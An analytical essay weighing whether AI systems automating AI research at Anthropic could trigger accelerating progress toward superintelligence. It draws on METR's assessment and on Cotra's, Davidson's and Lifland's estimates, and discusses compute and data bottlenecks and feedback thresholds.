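So full automation isn't enough, although the mathematician I. J. Good assumed in 1965 that it would be. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1% gain in software efficiency raises the pace of discovery by more than 1%. The gain affects that pace in two ways. Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and better AI researchers speed up discovery. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the first effect is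 well below 1%. If it were 0.5% for software, better AI researchers would have to add more than another 0.5%.

Fast progress doesn't show that the condition holds. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold and treats it like the reproduction number of an epidemic. A laboratory with more productive researchers moves faster without getting any closer to the threshold. A loop can also cross the threshold some time before anyone notices progress accelerating.

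### From double the progress to ten times the research

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. From this, Cotra estimates in three steps that Anthropic's researchers are working perhaps ten times faster.

Capability depends on effective computing power, the product of training compute and software efficiency, so their growth rates add. Suppose each used to supply half the growth. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress must triple in speed for the total growth rate to double, since half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2. If software used to supply two thirds of the growth, it has to speed up only 2.5 times. Cotra estimates a software speedup of 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because she is unsure about METR's figure and about how much of it AI caused.

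Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

software progress ∝ labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute stays on its old path, doubling software progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.

In Cotra's last step, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to maintain the doubled pace. She estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that after several months of this the speed-up is about tenfold, meaning each researcher works as if ten days passed in the office for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because people in large teams slow each other down.

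The result is very sensitive to METR's figure. This table repeats the first two steps, with software supplying half of the earlier growth. The top and bottom rows show paces that would not have surprised METR. The 1.7 is the part of the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI.

| Overall pace | Software progress | Speed-up of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
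| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. This is some evidence for a tenfold speed-up, but METR has found that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. Claude's 26% share of the work is another reason for doubt. If the company was doing ten times as much research as it could without AI, the 74% that people still led was itself more than seven times what the company could do without AI. That would have been a remarkable result for August, even with Claude helping on every task. Claude's share had probably grown by October, but a speed-up of four or five times is easier to believe than ten.

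### Why a year?

Cotra's extrapolation, which she calls naive, assumes that the acceleration compounds, with better models helping researchers build still better models sooner. In a simplified version, an "old year" is the amount of progress Anthropic used to make in a year, and the pace doubles with every old year of progress. At today's doubled pace, the next old year takes 6 months, the one after takes 3, then 1.5 and so on, so infinitely many old years would fit into 12 months. Some limit would stop the acceleration, but possibly not before superintelligence.

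The total depends mostly on the assumption about doubling. If the pace doubles only with every *two* old years of progress, the series takes 24 months. (If the pace rises smoothly instead of in steps, the total is about 9 months with doubling every old year of progress and about 17 months with doubling every two.) The slower assumption fits one of Lifland and colleagues' scenarios, in which AI's contribution rose from 1.2 times the old pace in May to 1.7 times in November. Anthropic made about one old year of progress in those six months, and at that rate AI's contribution takes two old years of progress to double.

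Lifland and colleagues report that a toy model of Davidson's also gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if software can keep accelerating without more chips. Their other methods forecast an earlier milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company reaches it roughly when it would rather have its AIs and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AIs. If the recent pace continues without accelerating further, the milestone arrives in July or September 2027, depending on whether the forecast allows for uncertainty in its parameters. Extending the staff's reported speed-ups gives mid-2028. All of Lifland's co-authors now expect the milestone in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

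The straight-line forecast matters most for anyone who doubts the feedback, since it doesn't depend on it, though it does need the recent pace to last. The group's record also calls for some caution. Less than three months before METR's assessment, the most aggressive version of their forecasting model put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November below 4%. They had a good reason to change their dates, but such a large error makes the model an unreliable guide to next year.

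### Shorter timelines, but not necessarily an explosion

Davidson separates the conclusion that AI will soon be able to do all AI research from the conclusion that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence. Cotra's extrapolation treats them as one. He thinks METR's assessment strongly supports the first, because Anthropic turned out to be closer to full automation, and moving towards it faster, than he had thought. He thinks it supports the second only moderately, and says the question "could still go either way".

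He reaches this view by going through the links. On METR's account, research labour grew a great deal while capability rose by only about two years' worth at the old pace, so the first link is much stronger than he had believed. He became only slightly more confident in the second link and a bit more confident in the third. Doubting the second link can mean accepting a stronger third. If AI labour didn't cause the faster progress, and staff numbers and experiment compute didn't grow unusually fast either, then the same effort must be producing more progress than before.

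This seems a better reading of the evidence than the naive extrapolation. METR measured one doubling of pace at one company, in a year when people led most of the research and the supply of chips kept growing. An intelligence explosion would need several more doublings with hardly any people involved and little growth in chips. Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make progress much faster. He put the speedup at two to three times in the 12 November version of his essay.

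### Computing power for experiments

Chips are the most serious limit on the loop. If labour and experiment compute count equally, making researchers 10 times as fast makes software progress only 3.2 times as fast, and making them 100 times as fast makes it 10 times as fast. If labour counts for one third and compute for two thirds, tripling the pace of software progress would have required Anthropic's researchers to work 27 times as fast. So the more compute limits research, the less likely it is that AI labour produced the acceleration METR measured.

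Davidson uses this to argue against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. Anthropic's progress sped up even though its training compute didn't grow any faster. Davidson first wrote that this "rules out" strong bottleneck views, but six days later he wrote only that it counts against the most extreme one. The weaker wording is right, because METR's finding doesn't test the more moderate view that compute caps progress at several times today's pace.

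Even the weaker claim depends on how much computing power went to research, as opposed to training. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers suddenly work faster has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. He uses Greenblatt's formula, which gives labour a weight of 0.55 and research compute 0.45, and concludes that AI caused less than half of the acceleration, not METR's 80%. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If labour and research compute grew in proportion, labour would account for 55% of the gain, and 55% of 80% is 44%. If research compute grew more slowly than labour, AI's share would be higher.

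It is unclear from older data how far labour can replace chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two versions of an economic model to figures they had collected from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, and got conflicting results. Those years also came before AI did much of the research.

A second problem is limited training compute. Some methods, like the transformer, bring large gains only at large scale, so researchers who can't build bigger models may stop finding them. Forethought considers the possibility that holding training compute constant would halve the speed of software progress, which would also halve *r*. If *r* fell from 2 to 1, successive doublings would each take 12 months instead of 12, 8.5 and 6, so progress would no longer accelerate. Davidson, who also wrote the Forethought essay, thinks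 this could very plausibly block an explosion.

However, METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, although it wasn't confident and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific ones. METR also cautions that much of the redacted evidence has more than one plausible interpretation. Even if compute doesn't become a bottleneck within a year, it could later, when AI labour has outgrown the supply of chips by much more.

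### Ideas that get harder to find

Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700, according to Cunningham and colleagues. That is about 2.5-fold a year, but companies needed ever more researchers and chips to keep it up. This is a real obstacle, but *r* already accounts for it because *r* measures how much research each doubling takes. The growing difficulty of finding new ideas is a further objection only if it grows faster than it used to, so that *r* falls as the loop runs.

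AI that does AI research could produce repeated jumps without a sustained acceleration if it mostly finds the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) starts from a common observation among researchers that AI agents contribute to frontier research by themselves but pick only the low-hanging fruit. It compares an agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. If the comparison holds, each new model should bring a burst of the improvements it can reach, followed by a lull until a more capable model arrives. The burst after a good model would then be a poor guide to progress over the following year.

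### Does limited data slow the loop or stop it?

Forethought's essay argues that finite data would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent progress from accelerating. The quantity of data matters least, because software progress partly consists of getting the same ability from less data, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments. The limit that human-quality data places on models and the lack of human writing about new techniques are more serious handicaps.

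Davidson mainly argues that these handicaps are about equally large at every stage. Losing the stock of human examples makes the first step beyond human level harder, but also the next step, by a similar amount. He would be surprised if data limits more than doubled the total time.

The argument is sound if the handicap is constant. Suppose three successive stages of progress would take 12, 8.4 and 5.9 months with no data problem, which corresponds to an *r* slightly above 2. The table adds a 50% penalty in two ways.

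| Stage | No penalty | Constant 50% penalty | Penalty compounds by 50% a stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Second | 8.4 months | 12.6 months | 18.9 months |
| Third | 5.9 months | 8.8 months | 19.8 months |

With a constant penalty, each stage still takes 70% as long as the one before. If the penalty instead grows by 50% a stage, the ratio becomes 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05, and progress slows down. Progress stops accelerating when the penalty grows by 43% a stage. When *r* is closer to one, slower growth in the penalty is enough to stop the acceleration, such as 12% a stage at *r* = 1.2.

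For work that computers can check, the evidence favours a roughly constant penalty, or even a shrinking one. In mathematics, models surpassed the best human proofs in 2026 without visible slowdown. AI research also has an advantage over most jobs because AI companies do it themselves. They can see where an AI researcher fails and write new tests and training tasks for that weakness. If AI finds a way to learn from a few examples, as people do, the paradigm tax disappears.

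But the penalty could compound if each generation of ideas takes longer to check than the last. Testing whether code runs faster takes minutes. Testing a new way of training may take a run of several weeks, and judging a decision about which line of research to pursue may take a year of results. If better research increasingly means making better decisions that are slow to check, each useful training example will take longer to produce than the one before. Human writing about AI would also become less relevant with every new technique, so the penalty might grow for a few stages before levelling off. Nobody can measure this yet, because no company has been through a stage without human researchers.

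### Research judgment

Judgment is also the skill that a shortage of data could affect soonest. According to Forethought's essay, companies have plenty of code to train on but far fewer demonstrations of good research taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running. Davidson accepts that this shortage might significantly delay the automation of AI research if skills learned by reinforcement learning keep transferring poorly. In that case, finite data would postpone the explosion, even if it couldn't stop one already under way.

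Published tests give little evidence of how large this gap is. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and neglect how researchers come up with ideas and choose between them. It cites one encouraging experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. The results of such ideas can be checked, so a company could train on thousands of past experiments. It is less clear how anyone would collect thousands of examples of choosing a whole research programme well.

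### Has the loop crossed the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues used existing data to estimate whether feedback from AI research is strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself. They put the threshold at a 15% gain in research productivity for each extra ECI point. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents came out. Over a year in which ECI rises by 14 points, 9% compounds to a 3.3-fold gain in productivity and 15% to a sevenfold one. They concluded that the feedback was too weak in September 2026 but getting stronger.

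METR published its assessment of Anthropic seven weeks later, and a rough update with the newer numbers gives one estimate below the threshold and one above it. Between Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model rose about 12 points on Epoch AI's index, from 161 to 173. Staff reported a fourfold speed-up in April and a twelvefold one in the autumn, an increase of 10% per point. Using Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6 for April and Cotra's tenfold for the autumn instead gives about 16.5%. The higher figure combines two people's estimates and assumes that AI caused most of the acceleration, so it can't confirm that AI did. By autumn the staff were also using internal models somewhat better than Fable 5.2, which would lower both percentages.

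The 15% threshold is a rough estimate, and crossing it for a while would not guarantee a long acceleration. The effects that Cunningham and colleagues add up can weaken as soon as people, chips or data run short. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors list these and other reasons why an acceleration might fade. They don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

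One of those reasons is that AI might rapidly get better at finding improvements to algorithms without improving as fast at other work. Scores on AI research tasks would then jump repeatedly, while the abilities that most customers pay for would improve at something closer to the old rate.
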